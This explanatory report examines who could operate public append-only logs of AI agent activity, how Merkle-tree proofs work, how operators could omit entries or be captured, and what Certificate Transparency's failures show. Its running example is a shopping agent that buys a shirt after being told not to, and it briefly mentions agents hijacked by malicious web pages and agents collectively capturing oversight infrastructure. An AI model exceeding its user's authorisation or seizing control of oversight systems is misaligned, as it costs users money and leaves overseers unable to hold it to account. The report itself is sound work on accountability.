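# Who would operate public logs of AI agent activity, and the risk of capture

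## What is a public log of AI agent activity, and what does its operator control?

A public log of AI agent activity is an append-only record of what autonomous AI systems did or promised, which outsiders can check without trusting the companies behind those systems. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks for someone with little supervision, such as booking travel, paying invoices or editing a customer database. In an append-only log, new entries go on the end, and nobody can alter or remove an old one without leaving evidence. The log operator is the organisation that accepts the entries, orders them, signs the state of the log and serves it to readers. Most of the design comes from Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs that has recorded websites' security certificates since 2013. Who should operate such a log for agents is an open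 question, and it matters because the cryptography constrains only part of what an operator does.

### A dispute that private records do not settle

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. When the shopper contests the charge, the retailer can show an order from the shopper's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task. The retailer received a valid access token, a piece of data that stands for a permission the shopper may have given weeks earlier, but the instruction not to buy never left the provider's systems.

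In a dispute over a purchase made by an AI agent, the agent platform holds the most important record and may have to pay if that record is believed. Mondaq's legal analysis *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* lists four parties to such a dispute (the user, the merchant, the payment firm and the agent platform), each with a plausible account and only part of the record. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, US law largely settles disputes between users and their banks but leaves open what happens between a user and a platform whose agent did more than the user authorised, and Visa's rules make the platform responsible for preserving the transaction records. Some retailers have moved the risk to the customer by contract. Thubron, in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, reports that Target's terms treat whatever the shopping agent buys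 as a purchase the customer authorised.

A private log does not help the shopper much here. The provider could delete the instruction, reword it, or write a clean history after the complaint arrives. A digital signature on the log does not prevent this, because the provider holds the signing key and can sign the new version too. An honest provider also cannot prove that it did none of this. Legislation that only requires records does not solve the problem. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but as Fortune points out, it would not expressly require verifiable evidence that spans different companies' systems.

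If the provider had sent a fingerprint of the instruction to an outside log when the shopper gave it, the provider could not have substituted a different instruction later. But the log would also have preserved a wrongly recorded instruction, and it would not have stopped the order. Fortune lists five things that accountability for agent purchases needs: a verifiable link between account, agent and task; limits specific to the task; linkage across the whole transaction; a check before each action; and records in which later changes can be detected. A public log supplies the last of these, and the companies involved would have to build the rest.

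### How the log makes tampering visible

The web had a version of this problem in 2011, when outsiders had no dependable way to see every certificate that a certificate authority (CA) had issued. CAs issue the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. In July 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and issued more than 500 fake certificates, which, according to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*, were used to intercept internet traffic from Iran. Certificate Transparency was developed in response. Its logs let website owners find certificates that should not exist, but do not prevent a CA from issuing them.

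A log relies on hash functions, which turn a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, usually 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same one. A log arranges these hashes in a Merkle tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the exact definition. It is an experimental revision that the industry has not adopted, but the logs in use build the same kind of tree. The operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains, called the root. With eight entries, the tree looks like this.

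```
                      root
                /              \
           H1234                H5678
          /     \              /     \
       H12       H34        H56       H78
      /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
     H1   H2   H3   H4    H5   H6   H7   H8
```

H6 is the hash of entry 6, H56 is the hash of H5 and H6 joined together, and each higher hash is made the same way from the two below it. The operator puts one fixed byte in front of an entry before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

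Suppose entry 6 is the shopper's instruction, and her bank wants to know whether it is in the log. The bank does not need the other seven entries. The operator sends it three hashes, called an inclusion proof: H5, H78 and H1234. The bank hashes the instruction to get H6, combines H5 with H6 to get H56, combines H56 with H78 to get H5678, and combines H1234 with H5678 to get a root. If this root matches the one the operator has published, entry 6 is in the tree.

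Proofs stay small because each added level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log with eight entries needs three hashes, since 2³ = 8. Thirty levels can hold 2³⁰ entries, or about 1.07 billion. A proof for a log with a billion entries therefore takes about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, which a phone can check in an instant.

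All of this depends on the bank having the right root. The operator therefore issues checkpoints, which CT's documents call signed tree heads. A checkpoint contains the number of entries, the root hash, the time and the operator's signature, so the operator cannot later disown a root it has signed.

A consistency proof shows that the log at one checkpoint extends the log at an earlier one without changing it. Say the bank kept a checkpoint from when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. The old root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The operator sends H56, H78 and H1234. The bank rebuilds the old root from H1234 and H56, and the new root from all three. If both match the checkpoints, the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had changed even one letter of entry 2, H1234 would be different and the bank's result would not match the old root. For a log of n entries, the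 proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, plus one.

Whoever submits an entry gets a receipt. In CT, the receipt is only a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. Because the operator may also serve a checkpoint as old as that delay, Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice the delay before anyone can see it in the log. CT logs have generally used a delay of 24 hours, so this can take up to two days. That is tolerable for certificates, which last for weeks or months, but an agent can order the shirt and the retailer can ship it well within that time. A log run on CT's timetable could therefore help settle disputes afterwards, but it would be too slow to help stop such actions. Other designs return a receipt only after adding the entry, and the receipt contains the inclusion proof.

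### Who checks what

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, an explainer from a group that builds log software, warns that people use "verifying a log" for four separate jobs and then forget some of them. Someone has to check that a given entry is included, that the log only grows, that every reader sees the same log, and that the entries themselves are not evidence of wrongdoing. Different parties are placed to do different parts of this.

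| Role | What it does | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Sends an entry and keeps the receipt | Its own entry still missing after the deadline | Events that other parties never submitted |
| Log operator | Accepts, orders, signs and serves entries | Entries in the wrong form or from a source it does not accept | Whether a well-formed entry is true |
| Witness | Signs a checkpoint only if it extends the last one it saw | A history that contradicts the earlier checkpoint | False entries, and entries that the operator turned away |
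| Monitor | Downloads the entries and reads them | Entries that should not be there and, with outside knowledge, gaps | Without help, that other readers are getting a different log |
| Relying party | Acts on what the log says | A missing or invalid receipt or proof | On its own, that the operator has shown others something else |
| Gatekeeper | Decides which logs count, and can make logging a condition of access | Breaches of its rules that its own checks or other people's reports bring out | Misconduct that leaves no evidence |

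In the shirt case, the agent's provider would be the obvious submitter, though the retailer or the payment firm could also submit. The bank is the relying party. Browsers are the gatekeepers for web certificates, but agents have no settled equivalent.

The monitor's role is probably the hardest to fill. A Merkle tree can give a short proof that an entry is in the log, but not that a list of search results is complete. According to transparency.dev, a monitor therefore has to download every entry at least once, even if it needs only a handful, because a search service run alongside the log could leave out the incriminating ones. (Another data structure, the verifiable map, can make search results checkable, but it adds complexity.) The monitor must also be able to recognize a bad entry. This is easy for the log of Go software packages, since anyone can check that no version of a package appears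 with two different hashes. For a certificate, only the owner of the domain can say whether the request was genuine. Agent logs would mostly resemble certificate logs in this respect. When an agent shops for someone, only that person knows what they asked for, and most shoppers are not going to run a monitor.

An operator can also show different versions of a log to different readers. Laurie and colleagues call it necessary to treat each log as "a trusted third party", because an operator that does this can get around the audits they describe. transparency.dev says nobody needs to trust the operator once readers have carried out the checks in full. The two positions seem to conflict, but they differ in whether readers exchange checkpoints. If two readers never do, every proof described above can succeed for both of them even though they hold incompatible logs. transparency.dev's *Can I Get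 a Witness Network* presents witnesses as the solution to this problem. The idea of an untrusted logger whom outsiders keep honest is older than CT. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* describes a design built around auditors who challenge the logger to prove that past events are still present. Such a design depends on there being auditors, and on someone giving them a reason to do the work.

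### What the mathematics leaves to the operator

The proofs protect entries once they are in the tree. Several decisions come before or around that, and the operator makes them.

The operator decides whom to admit. Anyone may submit a certificate to a CT log, but the certificate must trace back to a CA on the log's own list. Without a filter like this, junk entries would swamp the log. CT logs could take most of their lists from browsers, which already kept lists of trusted CAs. No comparable list of recognised agents or agent providers exists, so the operator of an agent log would have to draw one up or let someone else do so.

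The operator also decides what to refuse. The CT rules let an operator choose whether to accept submissions with certain defects, such as an expired certificate, and let it temporarily turn away even valid ones to protect itself against overload. These provisions are sensible, but they mean that a refusal does not by itself show bad faith. A submitter that is turned away gets no receipt, so it has nothing signed by the operator to show anyone.

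The operator also decides when to add an entry, within the merge delay, and the specification deliberately sets no upper limit on that delay. To a degree, the operator can choose whom to answer. Laurie and colleagues write that operators "should not" impose conditions on retrieving or sharing the data, which in internet standards is a strong recommendation, not a prohibition. They say monitors should treat entries that stay unavailable for an extended period as misbehaviour, without specifying how long that is.

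Finally, the operator can see who requests which records. When a browser fetches an inclusion proof directly from a CT log, the request reveals which website its user is visiting. A similar request to an agent log would reveal that a particular bank is looking into a particular purchase. An operator could also track individual readers by giving each a slightly different signed checkpoint and watching where it reappears, which is why the CT specification limits how often a log may issue checkpoints.

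### Capture, and how it differs from failure

The idea of capture comes from the economics of regulation. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit, because a few firms with a great deal at stake organise more easily than a large public in which each person has little. Stigler was writing about state powers, which a log operator does not have, but the imbalance of interests carries over quite well. A handful of companies would submit most of the entries in an agent log and would care intensely about how it is run, while the people it is meant to protect would hardly ever look at it.

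Capture of a log is control or influence that makes the log serve a party it is meant to hold to account, or a purpose its users did not accept. One form is omission, where an entry that the log's rules require is missing. Another is a split view, where the operator shows different readers inconsistent versions of the log, so that the shopper's bank sees the instruction and the regulator does not. A third is surveillance, where the log is complete and consistent but the operator, or someone with power over the operator, uses the entries or the queries to watch people. Chan recommends activity logs for agents in *Visibility into AI Agents*, but also warns that these records reveal a lot about users and that whoever collects them could turn to excessive surveillance or sell the data. The tree does not protect against this, because a log used for spying can still pass every proof.

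An honest mistake can produce the same symptoms as deliberate misconduct. Izenpe, a Spanish certificate authority that also ran a Certificate Transparency log, accidentally created a split view of its own log by reusing its production signing key for testing. The error came to light in May 2016, and Izenpe eventually lost its standing as a log operator. An observer can't tell from two conflicting signed checkpoints whether the cause was pressure, profit or a careless engineer. The cause may not matter much when deciding whether to keep relying on a log, but it does matter when choosing an operator, because better engineering can reduce accidents without removing a motive for misconduct.

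### What exists today

Certificate logs work at the scale of the whole web. Since 2018, Chrome and Apple's platforms have required newly issued certificates to comply with their CT policies. The logs have also exposed serious misconduct. According to Certificate Transparency, they showed that the certificate authority WoSign had backdated certificates and that Symantec had wrongly issued thousands, after which the major platforms stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

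No industry-wide public log of agent actions appears to be in operation as of early October 2026. In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued a general design for logs of signed statements, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). Individual proposals such as *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) and *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapt this kind of design to agents, but they are drafts.

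The record of CT is therefore good evidence about the data structure and how operators behave, but weaker evidence that a log for agents would receive many entries. Google stocked its first log in March 2013 with certificates that its web crawler had collected, which was possible because websites send their certificates to every visitor. A crawler can't collect the instruction that a shopper typed to her agent. Browsers can also reject a website whose certificate lacks a receipt from a log, but the retailer in the shirt case had no reason to ask for such a receipt before taking the order.

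## Whom do current proposals put in charge of the log?

A web crawler can't collect what people tell their agents, so every design for an agent log has to assign someone to write the entries. Three designs from 2026 assign this job to different parties. Under the AGTP Transparency Log (AGTP-LOG), which Hood proposed in May, the platform that issues agents their identities writes the entries and also runs the log. Under *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft posted in August on the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) website, agents sign their own entries and a separate registry keeps them. Under *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the services that an agent deals with sign the entries, so the retailer would sign them in the shirt case.

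None of these proposals is a standard. AGTP-LOG and the Agent Record are individual Internet-Drafts. Anyone may post one without the IETF's endorsement, and it lapses after six months unless the author renews it. Version 02 of Hood's AGTP-LOG was still the latest in late August and expires on 27 November 2026. According to its status page, no part of the IETF has taken it up. The IETF's *References to draft-hood-agtp-log* lists at least six drafts that cite it, and those six are Hood's own. The Agent Record is a first version, expires on 13 February 2027, and names its author only as "Maintainer". *Notarized Agents* is a paper by an independent researcher, with working code for a protocol called Sello. Figuera says that no services use it in 2026.

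The drafts can build on a finished standard, SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a general design by Birkholz and colleagues. It is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement, and a transparency service logs it and returns a receipt. AGTP-LOG uses SCITT's receipt format. Sello puts its own receipts in the same kind of signed envelope, while the Agent Record uses SCITT's vocabulary but defines its own formats.

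A shared receipt format does not settle who should operate the log, though. In the Agent Record, the agents are the issuers and the registry is the transparency service. Hood gives both roles to one platform, and describes this as SCITT's convention for issuers that keep their own logs. A bank that receives a valid receipt knows an entry is in a log, but it still has to find out who runs that log and what they have at stake.

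### Who signs the entries

When an AGTP platform activates an agent, it creates a signed founding document whose hash becomes the agent's permanent identifier. The platform must be able to log that it issued, revoked, suspended, reinstated or deprecated an identity, but it does not have to log anything the agent does. In the shirt case, an AGTP log could show that the shopping agent was in good standing on the day of the order, but it would not contain the instruction or the order.

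(The draft is also unfinished in a more basic way. The platform has to put the agent's identifier in the log entry, but the identifier is a hash of a document that must already contain the log's receipt for that entry. A later version could fix this, but nobody could build version 02 exactly as written.)

Hood presents the signing arrangement as AGTP-LOG's main advantage. Because the platform signs every entry, an agent cannot "forge, alter, or omit its own audit records". This is true of the agent and has some value, since an agent hijacked by a malicious web page could not erase the record of its own suspension.

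In a dispute over money, the party with a reason to falsify the record is usually a company. The platform may have to pay the refund, and under AGTP-LOG the platform holds the signing key, decides which entries to commit, and supplies the stated reason for each suspension. Hood acknowledges that a compromised operator could invent an agent, refuse valid entries, backdate entries or run two versions of the log, but answers that platforms typically guard such keys with special hardware and formal procedures, which makes a platform harder to compromise than an agent. Those precautions protect the key from theft but don't stop the platform from misusing it, so the claim that the audited party cannot forge its trail fails when the audited party is the platform. The draft also does not appear to require that the platform be a different company from the one that built or runs the agent.

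The Agent Record has a related problem, because an agent's signature is only as independent as whoever holds its key. A registry must therefore publish who holds each key, whether that is the agent itself, a platform, a household, several parties who have to sign together, or another option. The Agent Record states, "A signature proves exactly what its custody disclosure permits it to prove," but does not explain how to verify the disclosure.

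If the shopper's provider holds the agent's key, the provider still writes the record, as it does today, but it can't rewrite the record later without leaving evidence. The author concedes that whoever controls an agent's software can make it do anything, and claims only to prevent that party from denying it afterwards. That helps the shopper only if the provider logged her instruction at the time, which the draft doesn't require.

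In Figuera's proposal, the services an agent deals with create the log by signing receipts, and the agent's side writes none of it. If the company running the agent rewrites its own history, it cannot produce the signature of, for example, a retailer, because it does not have the retailer's key. The design assumes that at least one service the agent dealt with was honest. If a service colludes with the company, a single false receipt looks the same as a true one, although a transaction involving several services should have left receipts from all of them.

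However, this approach works poorly in the shirt case. The retailer's receipt would prove that the agent ordered a shirt, which nobody disputes. No outside service received the instruction not to buy, so none could sign a record of it.

Figuera compared Sello with seven similar projects and rated all seven as lacking signatures from the receiving service. That may be too strict for Signet, because the paper describes its servers as signing their responses with their own keys. Most of the other six place the signing key with the agent or the company operating it, which suggests that self-signed records remain the default.

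### Who may submit, and who decides what counts

AGTP-LOG has the narrowest rule on who can submit entries. Outside parties "MUST NOT be able to submit statements directly", in Hood's words, because the log attests to the operator's own decisions. The operator runs six checks before adding an entry, starting with whether the signature is its own and whether it is the named issuer. It notes rejected entries only in its private operational records. Neither a retailer with evidence against an agent nor a developer whose agent the platform turned away can put that information in the log.

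Certificate Transparency (CT) logs accept valid certificates from anyone. If only certificate authorities could submit them, a dishonest authority could keep a bad certificate out by not submitting it. AGTP-LOG lets platforms withhold entries in the same way, because the log accepts entries only from its operator. CT's record of exposing misconduct is therefore little evidence that such a log would expose it too.

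In the Agent Record, only someone with an agent's key or a "registry bearer credential" can write to that agent's record. The draft does not specify who may hold such a credential, which is odd because its design treats the registry as untrusted. Other registered agents can file signed claims about an agent, which appear in its exported record, or dossier. For example, a retailer's agent could file a complaint about a shopper's agent, and the shopper's agent could file a dispute, which would appear beside the complaint without replacing it.

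The proposal also puts two useful limits on the registry. It must not turn such claims into a reputation score, and it must not reassign an identity whose keys are lost unless the agent recorded a recovery arrangement beforehand. Without these limits, the registry might still decide which agents people trust, even if it could not alter any entry. Even with them, it can refuse entries.

With Sello, anyone can send data to the log, but the agent owner's software ignores any receipt that a recognised service did not sign. A "trust root operator", rather than the log operator, decides which services are recognised by signing a file that links each key to a service. Owners rely on a copy of this file no more than 24 hours old. The trust root operator could make all of a service's later receipts worthless by revoking the service's key. Figuera calls the file a stopgap, but any replacement would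 still need someone to vouch for services.

The log operator does not choose its customers either. An agent presents an authorisation token with each call, and the token can list the logs where the service should publish its receipt. If the agent's provider issues the tokens, the provider picks the logs.

### Who checks the operator

An AGTP platform "MAY invite a witness" to sign its checkpoints. Hood leaves it to a later version to specify how platforms select witnesses, how witnesses publish their keys, and what happens when their signatures conflict. The monitor's job is also undefined. Relying parties may require a witness's signature, but they have no agreed format for requesting one. For now, the operator decides who checks it, if anyone does. Hood also leaves open whether a platform could hand its log to a separate organisation.

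The Agent Record begins from the opposite assumption, that a registry "is NOT a trusted party". Witnesses check and sign its checkpoints, then publish their signatures somewhere the registry cannot write. Anyone who checks a dossier must report one of three verdicts:

- *Witnessed*: every proof is valid, and an independent witness has signed the checkpoint.
- *Consistent-unwitnessed*: every proof is valid, but nobody presented a witness's signature. Software must not report this as fully verified.
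- *Diverged*: a proof failed, or a checkpoint that a witness signed conflicts with the registry's.

The middle verdict is probably the best idea in the draft. Without it, a bank's software could show the same green tick whether outsiders watch the log or nobody does.

Even so, everything depends on the word "independent". The author calls witness independence the system's "security parameter", but does not define it or explain who would appoint or pay witnesses. One signature is enough for the top verdict. (How many witnesses a log needs is a question for a later section.)

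The only evidence of the design in use comes from the author, who reports that a registry called 1f916.ai serves a "self-governing community" of more than 600 AI agents, with new checkpoints and witness signatures every five minutes. That would be far quicker than the 24 hours CT logs have generally had. But the draft does not identify who runs the registry or its witnesses, and if the same person runs both, a relying party learns very little from a verdict of "witnessed". The author plans to have two outside developers reproduce the verdicts from the written specification alone. This would test whether the specification is clear, but not whether the witnesses are independent.

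*Notarized Agents* also relies on witnesses, and its first version uses Rekor, an existing public log built for software signatures. The log operator cannot forge receipts because it lacks the services' keys, and it cannot read their contents because services encrypt them for the agent's owner. It can still see some information about the receipts, which a later section covers.

The proposal leaves the log's operator in control of search. An owner finds receipts by searching the log for every entry linked to a particular token. Figuera gives the example of an operator that holds twenty matching receipts and returns only ten. All ten pass every check, and the owner has no sign that the others exist.

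Figuera also relies on the operator's clock more than most logs do. When a service revokes a stolen key, owners reject receipts that the log dated at or after the revocation and continue to accept earlier ones. They use the log's date because a thief could write any date into the receipt. This works against a thief acting alone, but an operator working with the thief could backdate the log entry. Witnesses limit how far, since an entry cannot be older than the last witnessed checkpoint that lacks it. With checkpoints every five minutes, an operator would have little room to backdate entries.

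### Who could collect the records at all

Chan bases the choice of who keeps activity logs on which companies can see what an agent does. The deployer, the company that runs the agent for its users, can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while a service sees only the calls that reach it. Chan therefore has both keep their own logs and does not propose an outside operator.

The main difficulty in designing an agent log is probably that the deployer, who could supply the fullest record, is often the party under suspicion. Services have less reason to protect the deployer, but each sees only a fragment of what the agent did. Figuera's design relies on these fragments to keep the log independent of the deployer, so the log may lack the part that matters, as in the shirt case.

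Contracts may also make logging harder. Chan wrote in early 2024 that some cloud providers already offered business customers language models with no logging, though Google's offer had a 72-hour retention period. A deployer that has promised not to keep a customer's records will find it hard to log them, even as hashes, unless it agrees with that customer on what it may record.

Collection becomes harder when there is no deployer. People can download a model and run an agent on rented or personal hardware. Chan considers two substitutes:

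- **Cloud computing providers** could notice unusually large deployments and ask the customer for proof of logging or similar measures. But a handful of firms dominate that market, and Chan warns that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society.
- **Services** could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. Users would then feel pressure to choose approved deployers, which might log excessively because a government demanded it or because they had captured their regulator.

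To soften this, Chan suggests open-source tools that let people add identifiers to their own agents, with an independent body to certify them. The model is Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free web certificates. Chan also raises the possibility of data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who may use the records. These proposals come closest in the paper to an independent log operator, but they cover identifiers and access to data, not running a log.

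People who run their own agents could also run their own logs. Jing Zhang's *Right to History* (2026), as Figuera describes it, proposes keeping a Merkle tree of the agent's actions on the owner's machine, where no outside company can tamper with the record or spy on it. But the owner must control the hardware. A retailer also has little reason to believe a log kept by the customer asking for a refund, unless outside witnesses signed its checkpoints when they were made.

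The most ambitious proposal is also the least specific about who would operate the log. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes supervised markets in which large numbers of AI agents trade with one another. It suggests recording transactions and decisions in an append-only ledger but does not name anyone to keep it. It is more specific about registration and oversight. To enter the market, each agent would need its key tied to a verified legal owner in a central directory, and several independent bodies would have the authority to investigate incidents and intervene. The ledger seems to be more for those bodies than for the public, since the tracking of vulnerabilities and incidents would be restricted to vetted people and designated monitoring systems, and the details of monitoring would be hidden from the agents.

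Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people could capture the central infrastructure, and that the agents themselves could do so if they became capable enough as a group. They propose "robust socio-technical solutions" to keep those in charge accountable and incorruptible, but this mostly restates the problem. Having several overseers would help if one were captured, but much less if they all relied on a single ledger whose keeper could leave entries out, because they would all miss the same evidence.

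The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Status in October 2026 | Who signs entries | Who may submit | Who checks the log operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hood's AGTP-LOG | Individual Internet-Draft, expires 27 November 2026 | The platform that issues agent identities, which also runs the log | Only that platform | Witnesses, if the platform invites any; the rules do not exist yet |
| The Agent Record | Individual Internet-Draft, expires 13 February 2027 | Whoever holds the agent's key | Holders of the agent's key or a registry credential; other registered agents can add claims | Witnesses that publish outside the registry's control; no test of their independence |
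| Figuera's *Notarized Agents* | Research paper with code; the author reports no adoption | The service that the agent called | Anyone, but only receipts from recognised services count | Witnesses check the log's history; nobody checks that search results are complete |
| Chan's activity logs | Research proposal | Not specified | Deployers and services keep their own logs | Not specified; data trusts could govern how others use the records |
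| Tomašev and colleagues' ledger | Research proposal | Not specified | Not specified | Several independent bodies oversee the market; nobody has the specific job of checking the ledger's keeper |

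## How can an operator leave entries out, and who would notice?

An entry can be missing from a log, or seem to be, for four reasons: nobody submitted it, the operator refused it, the operator issued a receipt but never added it, or the operator added it but is serving a checkpoint that predates it. In all four cases, a bank looking for the shopper's instruction would receive no inclusion proof, but the cases differ in what evidence remains and who holds it.

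### What evidence remains

If nobody submitted an entry, the log contains no trace of it, and the operator has done nothing wrong. Only the people and companies involved in the event have evidence of it. A shopper who used an agent might have a screenshot, and the agent's provider has its own records. With certificate logs, anyone who finds an unlogged certificate can submit it later, which partly solves the problem. But a retailer can't submit an instruction it never saw. A log could require each agent to number its entries, so that people could spot gaps in the series, but they still couldn't detect an instruction that the provider left out before numbering.

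If the operator refuses an entry, the submitter knows immediately but has nothing signed by the operator to prove it. It can keep its request and the error message, but others can't tell whether it made them up. Its best option is probably to have someone independent submit the same entry, which works only if the operator keeps refusing while others are watching.

The evidence is strongest if the operator issued a receipt and then never added the entry. The receipt is signed by the operator, identifies the entry and gives a time. Once the merge delay has passed, anyone with the receipt and a full copy of the log can show that the operator broke its promise to add the entry. They need the full copy because a CT-style tree keeps entries in order of arrival and has no short proof that an entry is absent. The submitter may be the only one who has the receipt, and a provider that wants to keep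 the instruction out of the log can delete the receipt.

An old checkpoint is harder for a single reader to recognise. Suppose the instruction is entry 6 and the bank gets a checkpoint from when the log had five entries. The signature is valid, and a consistency proof between the old log and the current one would succeed because the first five entries haven't changed. Any reader with a newer checkpoint can show that the instruction is in the log. The bank's only clue is the time in its checkpoint, and CT's rules let an operator serve a checkpoint as old as the merge delay. An operator could hide the old root's age by signing it with a new time, but anyone who obtained both that checkpoint and an earlier-dated one covering more entries could prove misconduct, because together they would show the log shrinking.

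### Why an append-only proof misses omissions

A consistency proof compares two trees, so it can't reveal an entry that was never in either. In the eight-entry log described earlier, the shopper's instruction was entry 6. If the operator had discarded it on arrival, the next submission would have become entry 6, leaving no gap. Every later proof would succeed because the operator would have built all the roots without the instruction.

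Omissions from a log are unusually hard to look for. Browsers already check websites against lists of dangerous sites and withdrawn certificates, but someone has to compile those lists first. Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues (2022) point out in *SoK*, a survey by Google researchers, that nobody can compile a list of all the certificates missing from a log.

The merge delay also makes omissions harder to detect, because until it ends no outsider can distinguish an entry that is waiting to be added from one that the operator has lost or thrown away. CT allows the delay so that a certificate authority can issue a certificate as soon as a log operator promises to include it, without waiting for the operator to rebuild the log's tree. Hosting companies advertise new certificates within minutes or hours, well under the usual 24-hour delay. Meiklejohn and colleagues warn that a shorter delay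 would place a heavier burden on operators and leave the job to large institutions, which already do most of it.

### What has gone wrong with certificate logs

The best record of how logs fail is Andrew Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*. Ayer has spent about nine years running a service that monitors certificate logs. The paper counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal, meaning the log could not recover and had to be retired.

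| What happened | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log issued receipts but never added the entries | 6 | 6 |
| The log added entries after the merge delay had passed | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for several days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed inconsistent checkpoints | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| The log served an inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| Someone compromised the log's private key | 1 | 1 |
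| **Total** | **23** | **16** |

Eleven of the 23 failures involved late or missing entries. Ayer attributes six failures to asynchronous merging, in which a log issues receipts before adding the entries, and another six to unsuitable ways of storing the data. Most of the rest were mishaps such as faulty configuration and, in two cases, cosmic rays. He lists no case in which an operator left something out on purpose. Ayer says the checks exist to catch malicious logs but have mostly caught innocent mistakes.

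The list is reassuring, but it is limited evidence of good intentions. Ayer marks the cause of four failures as unknown, though he thinks asynchronous merging is likely. Judging by his totals, all four appear to involve late or missing entries, which deliberate omission would also produce. The list also covers only failures that came to light, so it would not include an operator that refused a submission or dropped a single entry whose receipt nobody checked.

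Outsiders depend heavily on the operator's own explanation, as a case from 2025 shows. On 17 March, Google told the certificate authority DigiCert that some of DigiCert's logs were missing their deadlines. DigiCert investigated the next day and reported no major problem. On 27 March, Chrome's team wrote that it was regularly finding violations in two of the logs and asked DigiCert to stop accepting certificates there. DigiCert then found that a third log, Nessie 2025, had entries in its database that were still missing from the tree after several days.

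In *DigiCert working to address log issues*, Blevins (2025) gave the company's account. The databases were too small for the load, and someone had been submitting large numbers of certificates. One type of request rose between threefold and twelvefold around 19 March. Automated alerts had gone off, but the responsible staff did not know the system well, and it was unclear who should act. The account is detailed, unflattering and easy to believe, but nobody outside DigiCert could inspect the databases to confirm it. If an employee had removed one particular certificate during those weeks, the symptom would have been the same, and the same explanation would have accounted for it. The surge also suggests that an outsider could cause omissions by flooding a log that doesn't limit submissions.

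Ayer recommends that a log return a receipt only after it has signed and stored a new checkpoint that includes the entry. An overloaded log would then make submitters wait, rather than issue receipts for entries it might fail to include. If the log crashed before storing the checkpoint, the submitter would have no receipt and would know to try again. Ayer estimates that this change, along with simpler storage and better protection against configuration errors, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

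Meiklejohn and colleagues consider it infeasible for certificate authorities to wait for inclusion, which seems to contradict this advice, but they had in mind logs that could take hours. When they queried logs once a second in November 2021, Google's busiest logs had a new checkpoint every time, while Cloudflare's and DigiCert's had a new one every minute. Waiting a second, or even a minute, is quite different from waiting a day. A short wait would also suit agents better, since a shopping agent could hold a receipt with a real inclusion proof before it placed the order.

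The advice would also limit how a dishonest operator could leave an entry out. Once the entry is under a signed and stored checkpoint, the operator can't drop it without contradicting that checkpoint, so it would have to refuse the entry before then. A refused submitter has weaker evidence than one who can show a broken promise, but it finds out in time to use another log or stop the transaction.

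### How browsers check receipts

Someone still has to compare receipts with the log. Sending in test entries to see whether they appear works only if the operator isn't malicious, as Ristić explains in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (2022). A malicious operator can publish every test promptly and still hide the one certificate it wants to hide. The checker therefore needs receipts for real certificates, and only people's browsers reliably come across these.

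For years, browsers made little use of this position. According to Stark and Thompson's *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (2020), Chrome checked that a receipt had a valid signature but not that the certificate was in the log. (SCT stands for signed certificate timestamp, CT's name for a receipt.) Asking the log directly would have exposed users' browsing, and the logs were too large for a browser to keep its own copy. Meiklejohn and colleagues counted 5.8 billion certificates in the active logs that sort certificates by expiry date, and the hashes alone would take up 185.6 gigabytes.

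Chrome's solution was to check a small sample, with Google rather than the log answering the queries. It began in March 2021 with users who had chosen the browser's "enhanced" protection and already shared browsing data with Google. DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, then announced a version for users on the default setting, which he described as "more (but not perfectly)" private. It works roughly as follows:

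1. Chrome selects about one in 10,000 connections and picks one of the certificate's receipts at random.
2. It compares the receipt with a stored list of up to 1,024 popular ones. If the receipt is on the list, the check ends there.
3. Otherwise it sends Google the first part of the entry's hash. Google keeps copies of the logs and returns all the hashes it knows that begin the same way.
4. If the full hash is not among them, Chrome sends Google the certificate, its receipts and the name of the website. A browser on the default setting can send only three such reports, ever.

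For users on the enhanced setting, Chrome skips the lookup and uploads the details of every sampled connection. The Chrome team confirmed, in reply to Wang's *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (2022), that Chrome does no checking for users who have turned off Safe Browsing.

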